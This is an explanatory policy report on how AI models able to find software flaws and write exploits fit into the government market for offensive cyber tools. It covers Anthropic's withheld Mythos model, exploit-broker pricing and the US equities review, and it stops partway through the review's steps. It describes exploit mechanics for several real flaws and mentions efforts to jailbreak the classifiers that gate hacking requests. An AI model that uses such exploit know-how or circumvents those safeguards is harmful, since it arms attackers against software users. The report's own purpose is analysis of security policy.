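# State Demand for Offensive Cyber Capability and the Fate of Withheld Frontier Models

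## Software flaws, exploits and the AI models held back for finding them

Some software errors let an outsider take over the machine running the software. For decades, governments have bought knowledge of such errors and kept it secret so that their spies and soldiers could use it. Since April 2026, they have had a new source to consider in AI models that find these errors and write the code to exploit them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have kept some of these models from the public or opened them only to chosen users.

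### One flaw and its uses

A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical page from Anthropic, describes one that had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years. When another computer tried to identify itself to FreeBSD's file-sharing service, the service copied part of the request into a 96-byte space in memory. The code allowed up to 400 bytes, so a long request could overwrite up to 304 bytes of adjacent memory, including the record of which instruction to run next. An outsider who chose those bytes carefully could take control of the server.

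The flaw was a zero-day while FreeBSD's developers did not know of it, because they could not yet write a patch (a corrected version of the code). An exploit is working code or a method that uses a flaw. Here it was a series of six requests. The first five placed the attacker's data in memory piece by piece, and the last made the server add the attacker's key to the list of keys that open the administrator's account. The attack was easier because FreeBSD loads the core of the system at the same memory addresses every time, while Linux randomizes them. On a system that randomizes addresses, an attacker usually needs a second flaw that leaks an address before the overflow is of much use. Using the two flaws together is called an exploit chain.

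A patch protects only the machines where it is installed, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. They can now use that information quickly. An Anthropic model turned newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

Someone who discovers the FreeBSD flaw can report it to the developers, who will fix it. An intelligence service might prefer to keep it secret, log in as administrator and keep copying files until someone notices. A military planner might want the same access in order to wipe the server on a chosen day, which would probably alert the owner. Fixing the flaw prevents both uses on every patched machine, whether it belongs to a friend or an enemy. Not every flaw serves both purposes, since one that only crashes a computer is useful for disruption but nearly worthless for spying.

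A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Ordinary customers never receive the weights of Claude or ChatGPT. They send requests to computers that the developer controls, so the developer can refuse or filter a request, close an account or withhold a model.

### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found the FreeBSD flaw, and it also wrote the six-request exploit with no human help after the initial prompt.

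Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and let it read code, run the program and test its guesses. To spread the search across files, they first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, then started separate copies on the highest-rated files. A final copy judged whether each report was real and worth attention.

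The most quoted figure comes from a test in which Carlini and colleagues measured how often Mythos Preview and Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, could turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, and Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had already patched them. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

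According to a footnote, the target was a test version of one Firefox process without the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. The 181 figure therefore counts successful attempts against a weakened target, not separate flaws or ways into a Firefox user's laptop. The comparison between the models still holds, because Anthropic had also tested its earlier model's Firefox exploits without the sandbox and had called them "crude" for that reason. The evidence for full browsers is weaker. Carlini and colleagues report an exploit that chained four flaws and escaped the sandboxes, but they could not publish it because the flaws had not yet been fixed.

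Anthropic also regularly tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (full control of what the program does next). Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once and never got higher, while Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets.

The announcement highlighted two old bugs. The older had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver acknowledges which ranges of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked the end of each acknowledged range but not the start. Byte numbers wrap round at a maximum, like a car's odometer, so a start value very far from the real data could make two contradictory comparisons both come out true. The system then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach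 a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it this way. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The other bug was in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to read video. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each frame and uses 65,535 to mean "no slice here". A frame built with 65,536 slices contains one numbered 65,535, so the decoder treats empty space as a neighbouring slice and writes outside its allocated memory. The bug had been exploitable in principle for 16 years, and Anthropic noted that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could build a working exploit from it.

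These two flaws are impressive evidence of careful reading but modest weapons, since one crashes machines and the other does very little. A state would care more about the FreeBSD exploit, or about the nearly dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four Linux flaws to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine. However, after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model still could not remotely exploit any of the flaws it had found there.

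Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which would let it prove later that it had them. Anthropic also hired professional reviewers, who agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports and came within one level on 98%. The claim of thousands of serious flaws is extrapolated from that sample. Since Anthropic sent the reviewers the reports with the highest severity, the rest may be less reliable.

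Anthropic held the model back to give the makers of important software a head start and itself time to build filters against misuse. It had not trained the model to hack. The ability came with general progress in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at patching, so there was no separate hacking ability to remove. Users no longer needed much expertise either. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain most from such models in the long run, but think attackers could come out ahead in the short run if developers release them carelessly.

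### The curl maintainer's test

Daniel Stenberg founded and leads curl, a data-transfer tool used in practically every phone, car and server. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) recalled that the first Mythos scan of curl had found a single problem of low severity. According to his earlier post on the scan, Anthropic's programme for open-source projects had promised him access to the model but he never received it, so someone who already had access ran it for him on about 178,000 lines of code. The report of 6 May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team rejected three as false alarms and classed another as an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing" and that he saw no evidence that it was notably better at finding problems than earlier tools.

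He also said that this was only one codebase, and an unusually hard one. Other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reported that a June release fixed 18 flaws after a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. The scan can have supplied only one of them. Another 22 flaws followed in October, including one that Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, rated high, a grade that curl had given only twice since 2021. By November, curl had 81 confirmed flaws for the year. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that a newer Anthropic scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities that month. He accepted five, all of low severity, and the team judged another 36 to be real bugs but not security flaws.

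Stenberg's experience is good evidence that a Mythos scan does not find every flaw in a codebase, and that the model labels too many bugs as vulnerabilities. It is weaker evidence against Anthropic's main claim. The curl scan tested how well the model finds flaws, and Anthropic had written that models already on sale could find many hundreds of them. Mythos Preview improved greatly on its predecessor in writing exploits, which nobody tested on curl. Stenberg also thinks that all modern AI models are now good at finding flaws. If he is right, keeping Mythos Preview from the public did more to limit the supply of working exploits, which intelligence services and militaries need, than to keep flaws hidden.

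### Degrees of withholding

"Withheld" covers several arrangements, the most restrictive of which is internal use only. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2", apparently more powerful than its best Mythos model. Its staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release. An unreleased model is therefore not always one that its maker considers too dangerous.

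In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that both Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and the companies were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. The article's more than two dozen sources are unnamed, but neither company's reply disputed that such models exist. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models had indeed been behind some of the industry's worst security incidents. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, calls these systems "undisclosed models" and estimated their lead over public models at about two months in early 2026.

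There is no well-documented case of a model that was held back for its hacking skill and that only a government may use. The closest thing is a provision in a June 2026 US executive order for a voluntary preview, in which the US government gets certain models before any other trusted partner, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains. Later that month, OpenAI postponed the public launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. A small group of vetted partners still got the model, and OpenAI gave the authorities those partners' details.

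Access for selected partners is the best-documented arrangement because of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview. Its eleven launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), a few US agencies had the model by late April, including the National Security Agency but not CISA, which helps defend civilian networks.

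On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200 (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026). The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water, healthcare and hardware, and they had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October the company moved the members into a larger scheme that has three tiers of access and accepts applications from security teams.

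OpenAI built its own version, Trusted Access for Cyber, which offers a model with strong safeguards to the wider public and a variant that refuses less to vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). The variant available in April was GPT-5.4-Cyber. Its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went to the federal government and "critical cyber defenders", according to Nextgov's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026). In June, OpenAI loosened its restrictions further. The company took the same approach in September with a stronger model, Astra. It announced a broad release but at first limited the most powerful hacking capabilities to trusted testers, because the model had reached what OpenAI classes as a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead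 of IPOs* (2026).

The loosest form of withholding is to release a model publicly but block its dangerous uses. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Anthropic states that they are the same underlying model. They differ in their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests. When the classifiers detect a request to Fable 5 about hacking, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The same happens with most questions on biology and chemistry, and with attempts to train a rival model on Fable's output. More than 95% of sessions never trigger the switch.

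The strength of the safeguards is less certain. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across the board, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic wrote in its 2 June announcement that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release, yet Fable 5 was on sale within about a week. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then took both models offline because of US Commerce Department export controls. Anthropic later restored them.

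### A scarce capability in private hands

About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview after the June expansion, but Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need tools of that class. The scarcity may not last, since Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. While it lasts, the model is worth a great deal to a state. A single secret flaw stops working on any machine that gets the patch, but a model that finds flaws and writes exploits can keep producing new ones. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) reported that within days of the April announcement, American spy agencies were discussing what such tools might do for friends and adversaries.

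The companies nevertheless decide who gets the capability, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out, and they have a commercial interest in the decision because they can sell selective access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to this work. In late April the White House was still negotiating with the company for access to Mythos Preview. A government that wants such a model has to reach an agreement with its owner, compel the owner to hand it over, or steal the weights.

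## How governments buy exploits

Governments have been buying exploits from private sellers for about twenty years. The contracts, middlemen and prices in this trade are the nearest benchmark for what a withheld model might be worth to a state. Most deals are secret. The most detailed public record comes from the 2015 leak of emails from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments.

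### One sale, from researcher to agency

In *Hacking Team*, Tsyrklevich (2015) used the emails to trace how the company acquired its exploits. One was for the PDF viewer Adobe Reader, and the exploit's developer had submitted it to Netragard, an American exploit broker. Brokers buy exploits from researchers to resell, or sell them on the researchers' behalf for a commission. Their customers are mostly governments and government contractors. Netragard officially sold exploits only to US buyers, so Hacking Team dealt with it through an American representative, with Netragard's knowledge.

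Netragard first asked $100,000 for an exploit for Adobe software, and Hacking Team eventually paid $80,500. A buyer tests an exploit against the software versions in the seller's specification before accepting it. Hacking Team found that this one failed on 64-bit Windows 8.1, but Netragard replied that the specification had never included that version. The exploit's developer offered to add support for it for another $30,000, and Hacking Team apparently declined. Adobe patched the flaw in May 2015, less than a year after the negotiations began.

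The contract protected the buyer against an early patch. For any exploit above $40,000, the buyer paid half the price first and the rest in two equal instalments. If a patch came out before the last payment, the buyer owed only part of the total. Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer who sold to Hacking Team directly, accepted similar terms. In October 2013 he gave the company three days to test an exploit for Flash, a browser add-on, and then received $45,000 over three months. A later Flash exploit cost $39,000. A patch came out within a month, so Toropov supplied a replacement for free.

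Buyers pay more for exclusivity. Toropov charged about three times as much for an exploit that he promised not to sell to anyone else. Another broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, asked $105,000 for exclusive use of a Firefox exploit and $84,000 without it. The buyer has to trust the seller to keep such a promise. A vulnerability is only information, as the think tank New America points out, so a seller can pass it on again at no cost and other people can rediscover it. Netragard's contract also let the broker keep its developers' identities secret and barred the buyer from recruiting them until a year after the contract ended.

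Brokers usually take a modest commission. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI research agents compiled from court records, leaks and news reports, cites one broker who took 17% from companies and 15% from governments.

Hacking Team built the exploits into its surveillance software and sold the package to police forces and intelligence services. A $575,000 invoice to the US Drug Enforcement Administration included full access to the company's zero-day exploits. An agency that buys this way gets a working product and may never learn who found the flaw. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, explains that agencies with their own engineers can buy single exploits, while others pay for a complete service in which the contractor guarantees to keep the product working for a set period.

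### From private deals to published prices

Early sellers had little idea what their work was worth. In 2007, the security researcher Charlie Miller described offering a Linux flaw to US agencies. One bid $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, then paid $50,000 without that condition.

The French company Vupen, founded in 2008, turned such one-off deals into a subscription. The US National Security Agency (NSA) bought twelve months of its exploit service in 2012, though the price is redacted in the released contract. Comparable firms charged about $2.5 million a year for roughly 25 zero-days, or about $100,000 each, and Vupen told Hacking Team that a good exploit cost the same amount. For 2013, the NSA budgeted $25.1 million for secret purchases of vulnerabilities.

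Vupen's leaders later founded Zerodium, which in November 2015 became the first broker to publish a full price list. Crowdfense, based in Dubai, launched a $10 million buying programme in 2018 and had tripled it by 2024. Operation Zero, a Russian broker founded in 2021, sells only to the Russian state and Russian companies. The US Treasury sanctioned it in February 2026.

Most of this history comes from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, which is useful but second-hand and sometimes wrong. For example, it counts two negotiations between Hacking Team and Vulnerabilities Brokerage International as sales, although neither deal appears to have closed, judging by the emails. Some of the main dated prices, excluding those two, are below.

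| Date | Item | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Linux flaw, Miller to a US agency | $50,000 | Paid |
| 2012 | iPhone exploit, to a US government contractor | $250,000 | Paid |
| 2013 | Flash exploit, Toropov to Hacking Team | $45,000 | Paid |
| 2014 | Adobe Reader exploit, Netragard to Hacking Team | $80,500 | Paid |
| 2015 | iPhone chain, Zerodium | $500,000 | Advertised |
| 2016 | Method for unlocking an iPhone 5C, Azimuth Security to the FBI | $900,000 | Paid |
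| 2019 | Android chain, Zerodium | Up to $2.5 million | Advertised |
| 2023 | iPhone or Android chain, Operation Zero | Up to $20 million | Advertised |
| 2024 | iPhone exploit, Crowdfense | $5–7 million | Advertised |
| 2024 | Chrome exploit, Crowdfense | Up to $3 million | Advertised |

The advertised prices are the maximum for the best possible product and also serve as publicity. The compilation, citing a 2022 academic study of brokers, estimates that sellers receive 30% to 70% of the advertised price. None of the confirmed payments it lists for a single exploit reaches $1 million, though the most expensive deals are probably also the best hidden.

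The compilation emphasises a larger gap between offered and actual prices. Operation Zero paid $1.3 million for eight exploits that Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, had stolen from his employer. That is about $162,000 each, less than a hundredth of the broker's $20 million offer. But the offer was for a complete exploit chain for a phone that needs no action from the victim, and someone selling stolen goods cannot easily shop around for a better price. The case shows that the $20 million offer is a poor guide to ordinary payments, but it leaves open what Operation Zero would pay for such a chain.

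### Why phones cost more than network equipment

Phone exploits are expensive mainly because one flaw is rarely enough. An attacker may need one exploit to run code inside a browser or messaging app, another to escape the app's sandbox, and a third to control the core of the operating system. All of them have to work together on the exact software version the target's phone runs, and a patch for any one of the flaws can break the attack.

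According to DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees, a zero-day exploit for a widely used product now takes 6 to 18 months of full-time work, compared with days or weeks in the early 2000s. They estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide can do this work well. Sellers may have just one or two paydays a year, so the price of a successful exploit has to cover the months without income. Demand is also high because Apple's and Google's systems run about 99% of the world's phones.

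Network appliances are devices such as routers, storage boxes and the gateways that employees use to connect to an office from home. Many accept connections from the internet by design, so a single flaw that an attacker can exploit without logging in can give them control, as in the FreeBSD attack. In 2014 Netragard listed an exploit for a Netgear device at $80,000. A decade later, a seller on a criminal forum offered an exploit for Fortinet's gateway software for about $30,000, or $60,000 for exclusive use. These are asking prices, and too few to establish a market rate, but they are a tiny fraction of what brokers advertise for phone exploits.

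A cheap exploit can still be useful to a spy, since an office gateway can lead to everything behind it. Many operations need no zero-day and rely on phishing emails or on "n-days", which are known flaws that the target has not yet patched. DeSombre Bernsen compares a zero-day to an F-35 fighter jet and an n-day to a commercial drone. The jet can do things the drone cannot, but both can deliver a payload.

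### American contractors and Chinese state supply

The US government develops some exploits itself and increasingly buys others through large defence contractors such as L3Harris, RTX and Peraton. When these companies cannot meet a requirement, they turn to small research firms and individual hackers, many of them abroad. The small firms struggle to sell directly because exploit contracts are often classified and require security clearances, audited accounts and approved premises. Foreigners generally cannot get the clearances. Their work can still reach the government through layers of middlemen, each of whom adds to the price.

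A former official of the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who did not know the market might sell a good bug for $100,000. By the time it reached a government customer, it could cost $750,000 to $1 million. Commissions alone cannot explain this increase. Three middlemen who each kept 17% of their selling price would raise $100,000 to only about $175,000. The rest must have other causes, such as middlemen buying cheaply from uninformed researchers, or the cost of testing an exploit and combining it with others.

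Secrecy also causes waste. Some agencies will not tell suppliers which products they want to attack, so a firm may spend months on an exploit that nobody will buy. Others have bought a company's whole catalogue to hide which item they needed. Agencies tend to keep their suppliers to themselves and rarely buy together, so the government may pay twice for the same flaw. They also insist that exploits be stealthy and reliable, and may send one to an outside tester who competes with the seller.

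Resellers also act as middlemen. *Mythical Beasts*, the Atlantic Council's study of intermediaries (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), distinguishes brokers, who usually sell a single component, from resellers, who repackage a whole product with training and support. In 2021, for instance, Bangladesh bought surveillance technology from the spyware group Intellexa. Intellexa's reseller sold it to a broker, Toru Group, a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands. Each extra company makes it harder to see who made a tool and who is using it. The wider spyware market has more than 500 entities in over 40 countries, according to *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026).

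China relies much more on domestic hackers. Its ten largest national hacking contests average over 11,000 participants each, while the leading US government-backed contest has about 2,000. In 2018 the government effectively stopped Chinese hackers from competing abroad and required them to report flaws found in domestic contests to the Ministry of Public Security. The best-known of these contests, the Tianfu Cup, began that year. A researcher at the security company Qihoo 360 won $200,000 there for an iPhone exploit chain that the authorities later used against Uyghurs. At the time, Zerodium was advertising up to $1.5 million for an iPhone chain.

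The Tianfu Cup's total prize money peaked at $1.88 million in 2021 but was about $140,000 in both 2023 and 2026. One possible reason is that the state no longer needs to pay so much. Since 2021 it has required companies operating in China to report newly discovered flaws to the government within 48 hours. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, also runs a vulnerability database, and the number of companies supplying it with flaws grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023.

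Chinese agencies also pay firms to carry out the hacking, leaving the firms responsible for any exploits they need. Leaked files from one such firm, iSoon, show that it sold intrusion services and stolen data as well as tools. Its website listed more than fifty clients, including provincial and city police. It charged $55,000 to break into Vietnam's economy ministry.

DeSombre Bernsen also found that China gets more use out of each flaw. Elite teams seem to receive a zero-day first, and other groups get it once someone has discovered the attack. In early 2021 a Chinese group was exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email servers before anyone had reported it to the company. Several other Chinese groups were using the same exploit before Microsoft released a patch on 2 March, and mass attacks began the next day. American agencies would usually worry more about being caught than China's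 operators, who have little reason to because indictments and sanctions have rarely hurt the officials who direct them.

The American half of this comparison is better documented. It draws on about thirty experts, including executives and officials from the US and its closest intelligence allies. The security newsletter Risky Business called it "excellent" in *Comparing the American and Chinese 0day Pipelines*. The Chinese half depends more on leaks and outside analysts, but the contest rules and the reporting law are public, and they leave little doubt that Beijing can obtain many flaws that Washington would have to pay for.

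### Export controls and the Pall Mall Process

Governments have tried to restrain this trade while remaining its main customers. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty states coordinate export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control list after reports that repressive governments were using products like Hacking Team's. The early results were poor. Tsyrklevich found that Italy had given Hacking Team blanket permission to export, and that the company's sales had continued to rise and its suppliers had stayed with it.

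Sellers and buyers can also use resellers to get around trade restrictions. The spyware company Quadream set up a reseller in 2017 to promote its products outside Israel and avoid European export controls, according to Roberts and colleagues. A year later, Bangladesh used resellers in Hungary and Thailand to buy Israeli surveillance technology, even though Bangladeshi law banned direct trade with Israel.

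Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree on principles for developing, selling, buying and using commercial hacking tools. Early proposals included encouraging more countries to adopt equities reviews, in which a government decides whether to use a secret flaw or have it fixed. Later work focused on international law and guidance for individual states. Roberts and colleagues welcome the mention of intermediaries in the 2025 code for states, but object that the code groups brokers and resellers together and contains little about what they do. An individual who sells one exploit may need different rules from a company that sells complete spyware.

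China had not joined the Pall Mall Process by mid-2025. Neither that process nor the Wassenaar Arrangement stops a government from buying exploits for its own intelligence service. Both are better suited to limiting sales to abusive customers than to reducing overall demand for secret flaws.

### What AI does to the market

The price of an exploit has always depended on how few people could write one, but AI might quickly change that. In August 2026, the security firm XBOW showed how one of its researchers, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, had used AI agents to build an exploit chain from three flaws. The chain could take over a Windows computer when its user opened a web page in Chrome. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model whose public launch OpenAI had postponed in June. They searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas and drafted the exploits, while researchers chose targets, challenged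 results and decided which pieces to combine.

XBOW used a public OpenAI model to build a full-chain Chrome exploit in six days, with about $40,000 in AI charges by its own count, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). Dolan-Gavitt estimated that, before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months. Google paid XBOW the $250,000 as a reward for reporting the flaws so that Google could fix them, so the amount is weak evidence of what a government would have paid to keep them secret.

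Crowdfense's 2024 offer of up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit is a better comparison. If sellers receive 30% to 70% of such maximum offers, the actual price would be between $900,000 and $2.1 million. XBOW's AI charges were less than a twentieth of the lower figure.

However, that figure leaves out much of what a government pays for:

- **Earlier work and wages.** XBOW had been working on Chrome since January, and its first full chain took two months. The $40,000 covers neither that work nor anyone's salary.
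- **Reliability and testing.** Google needed proof that the chain worked. An intelligence agency would also want to know how often it failed on different machines.
- **Stealth.** A failed or clumsy attempt can leave traces that alert the target and expose the operation.
- **Maintenance.** Chrome updates itself often, and somebody has to repair the chain when an update breaks it. Google fixed one of the three flaws less than three weeks after XBOW finished, though only because XBOW had reported it.

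Even if these items raised the cost tenfold, to $400,000, the chain would still cost less than half the lowest estimated price. The saving therefore looks real, but the estimate rests on one firm's success with unusually skilled staff, and it compares a 2026 production cost with a 2024 offer. If many firms can match that cost, the price should fall too.

The cost of finding a flaw has dropped even faster, at least in a test reported in *The falling cost of a hack* by Xint, which sells AI security testing. Xint asked seven publicly available models to find a real critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The flaw was not in their training data. The best model in an early attempt spent 25 hours and $350 without finding it. In July a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

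These are a vendor's figures for a flaw that Xint already knew existed. Someone searching for an unknown flaw must also pay for the runs that find nothing, as Anthropic did with OpenBSD. Xint's models also only had to find the flaw. A Chrome exploit would still have to get through the sandboxes and work reliably, so replacing one would cost more than the $4 discovery.

As flaws become easier to find, secret ones also become riskier investments. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, an August article for the security firm Margin Research, d'Antoine (2026) proposes the term "half-day" for a zero-day in software that AI models are already searching heavily. She describes such a flaw as "halfway to n" before the researcher has even found it. The exploit still works, but a buyer has to assume that somebody else will find the flaw soon and that a rival may already have it.

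D'Antoine argues that half-days still have value, but that buyers will have to weigh the risk of losing them much earlier. She expects the supply to swing quickly between glut and shortage, depending on the target and on which models are openly available. Margin Research works in this industry and her argument is partly a forecast, but XBOW's experience supports it. Google already knew about one of the flaws in the chain, and XBOW had to replace it with a backup.

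If she is right, the old contracts will suit both sellers and buyers less well. Instalments that stop after a patch would leave sellers with more of the losses, so sellers would probably ask for more money up front. Buyers would want shorter commitments or guaranteed replacements. Governments might pay less for each exploit but spend more overall, because they would need to replace exploits more often. Flaws in obscure or closed systems that the models rarely examine could keep their value for longer.

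### Buying a generator instead of an exploit

A model that produces exploits most resembles the old Vupen-style subscription, which also promised a stream of new flaws. Subscribers got whatever the company's researchers found, whereas a government with its own copy of a model could choose the target, search at any time and start again after a patch. If XBOW could repeat its result 25 times, the AI charges would total about $1 million, while 25 Chrome exploits at Crowdfense's highest advertised price would cost $75 million. Nobody has shown that the result can be repeated so reliably, but the difference in cost shows why a state might value the model far above any single exploit it produces.

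A model that generates exploits could also keep the state's interests hidden. An agency that asks a broker for an exploit against a certain phone reveals something about its targets, so some agencies refuse to specify what they want. An agency that ran the model on its own computers would reveal nothing to a supplier. If it used the model through the developer's servers, the developer could see its requests, and the agency might reveal more than it would by buying from a broker.

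The buyer would also take over much of the contractor's work. A broker's exploit comes with a specification and a test period, and sometimes a replacement if it fails. An exploit written by a model comes with none of these, so the buyer would need its own experts to check it, make it stealthy and keep it working. Most police forces, unlike the NSA, do not have such experts. For them, a finished product with support could still be the better purchase, even if its maker had used the same model to build it.

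An exploit loses value when a patch arrives, whereas a model loses value when rivals get comparable models or when defenders use such models to fix the same software first. An exclusive licence would not prevent this loss, since another developer could train a similar model without breaking any contract.

Finally, a government that buys an exploit usually keeps the code and can go on using it after falling out with the broker. Access to a withheld model is more like a rental unless the government also has the weights, because the developer can end it immediately by closing the government's account.

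## How governments decide whether to keep or disclose a flaw

Some governments use an equities review to decide whether to exploit a zero-day or report it to the product's maker. "Equities" is official jargon for the interests that different agencies have at stake. The NSA, for example, may want to spy through a flaw in software that the Treasury relies on. The best-documented review is the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). According to *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026), even the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to report them.

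### From secret policy to public charter

In January 2008 President George W. Bush signed a directive that asked agencies to plan how offensive capabilities could help defend American systems. That work led to a secret policy on flaws, dated 16 February 2010. It required agencies to submit newly discovered flaws for review by other agencies, and the NSA handled the paperwork.

The policy came to public attention because of Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. To check that a connection is alive, one computer using OpenSSL can send another a short text and state its length, and the other sends the text back. The faulty code didn't check the stated length against the actual text, so someone who sent one byte but claimed to have sent 64 kilobytes got the rest from the server's memory, which might hold passwords or encryption keys. Researchers announced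 the flaw on 7 April 2014. Four days later Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years, which the government denied.

Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, answered with a blog post on 28 April. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (Gaudion, 2024) opens with the post's best-known line, that a "huge stockpile of undisclosed vulnerabilities" would not serve national security if it left the public unprotected. But Daniel defended keeping some flaws, because disclosing them can mean losing intelligence about a terrorist attack. He listed nine questions he wanted agencies to answer, including whether the government would notice if somebody else exploited the flaw and whether it could use the flaw briefly before disclosing it. He added that the White House had revived its efforts that spring to apply the existing policy, which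 suggests that agencies had not been following it very closely.

In 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained a redacted copy of the 2010 policy through a lawsuit. In 2016 two former White House officials, Ari Schwartz and Robert Knake, proposed publishing the criteria, reviewing kept flaws periodically, moving the secretariat from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security, and banning non-disclosure agreements with people who sell flaws. The blog CyberSecPolitics (2016) attacked both the process and the proposals, arguing that an equities review assumes a coherent national cyber strategy, which the US arguably lacked.

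The White House published a new charter on 15 November 2017. It adopted the first two of Schwartz and Knake's ideas but not the others. In *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities*, Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson (2017) welcomed the charter as a reversal of the earlier secrecy and urged other governments to take up the issue. The charter is still only executive policy. The PATCH Act of 2017, a bill to put the process into law, did not pass.

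### The charter, step by step

The charter calls for disclosing a flaw unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. It applies to federal agencies and their staff, including contractors, and covers commercial, open-source and industrial products.

A flaw enters the process only if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" means that the government learned of it after the 2010 policy took effect. A flaw counts as publicly known once the product's maker is aware of it, even if nobody else is. Badly configured devices and products designed without any security do not qualify.

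A qualifying flaw then goes through these steps:

1. **Submission.** The agency that has the flaw notifies the secretariat, still the NSA, as soon as practicable. It describes the flaw and the affected products, and recommends disclosing or restricting it.
2. **Notification.** Within one business day, the secretariat tells the contact at every participating agency and asks whether that agency has an interest at stake.
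3. **Response.** An agency that claims an interest has five business days to agree or disagree with the recommendation.
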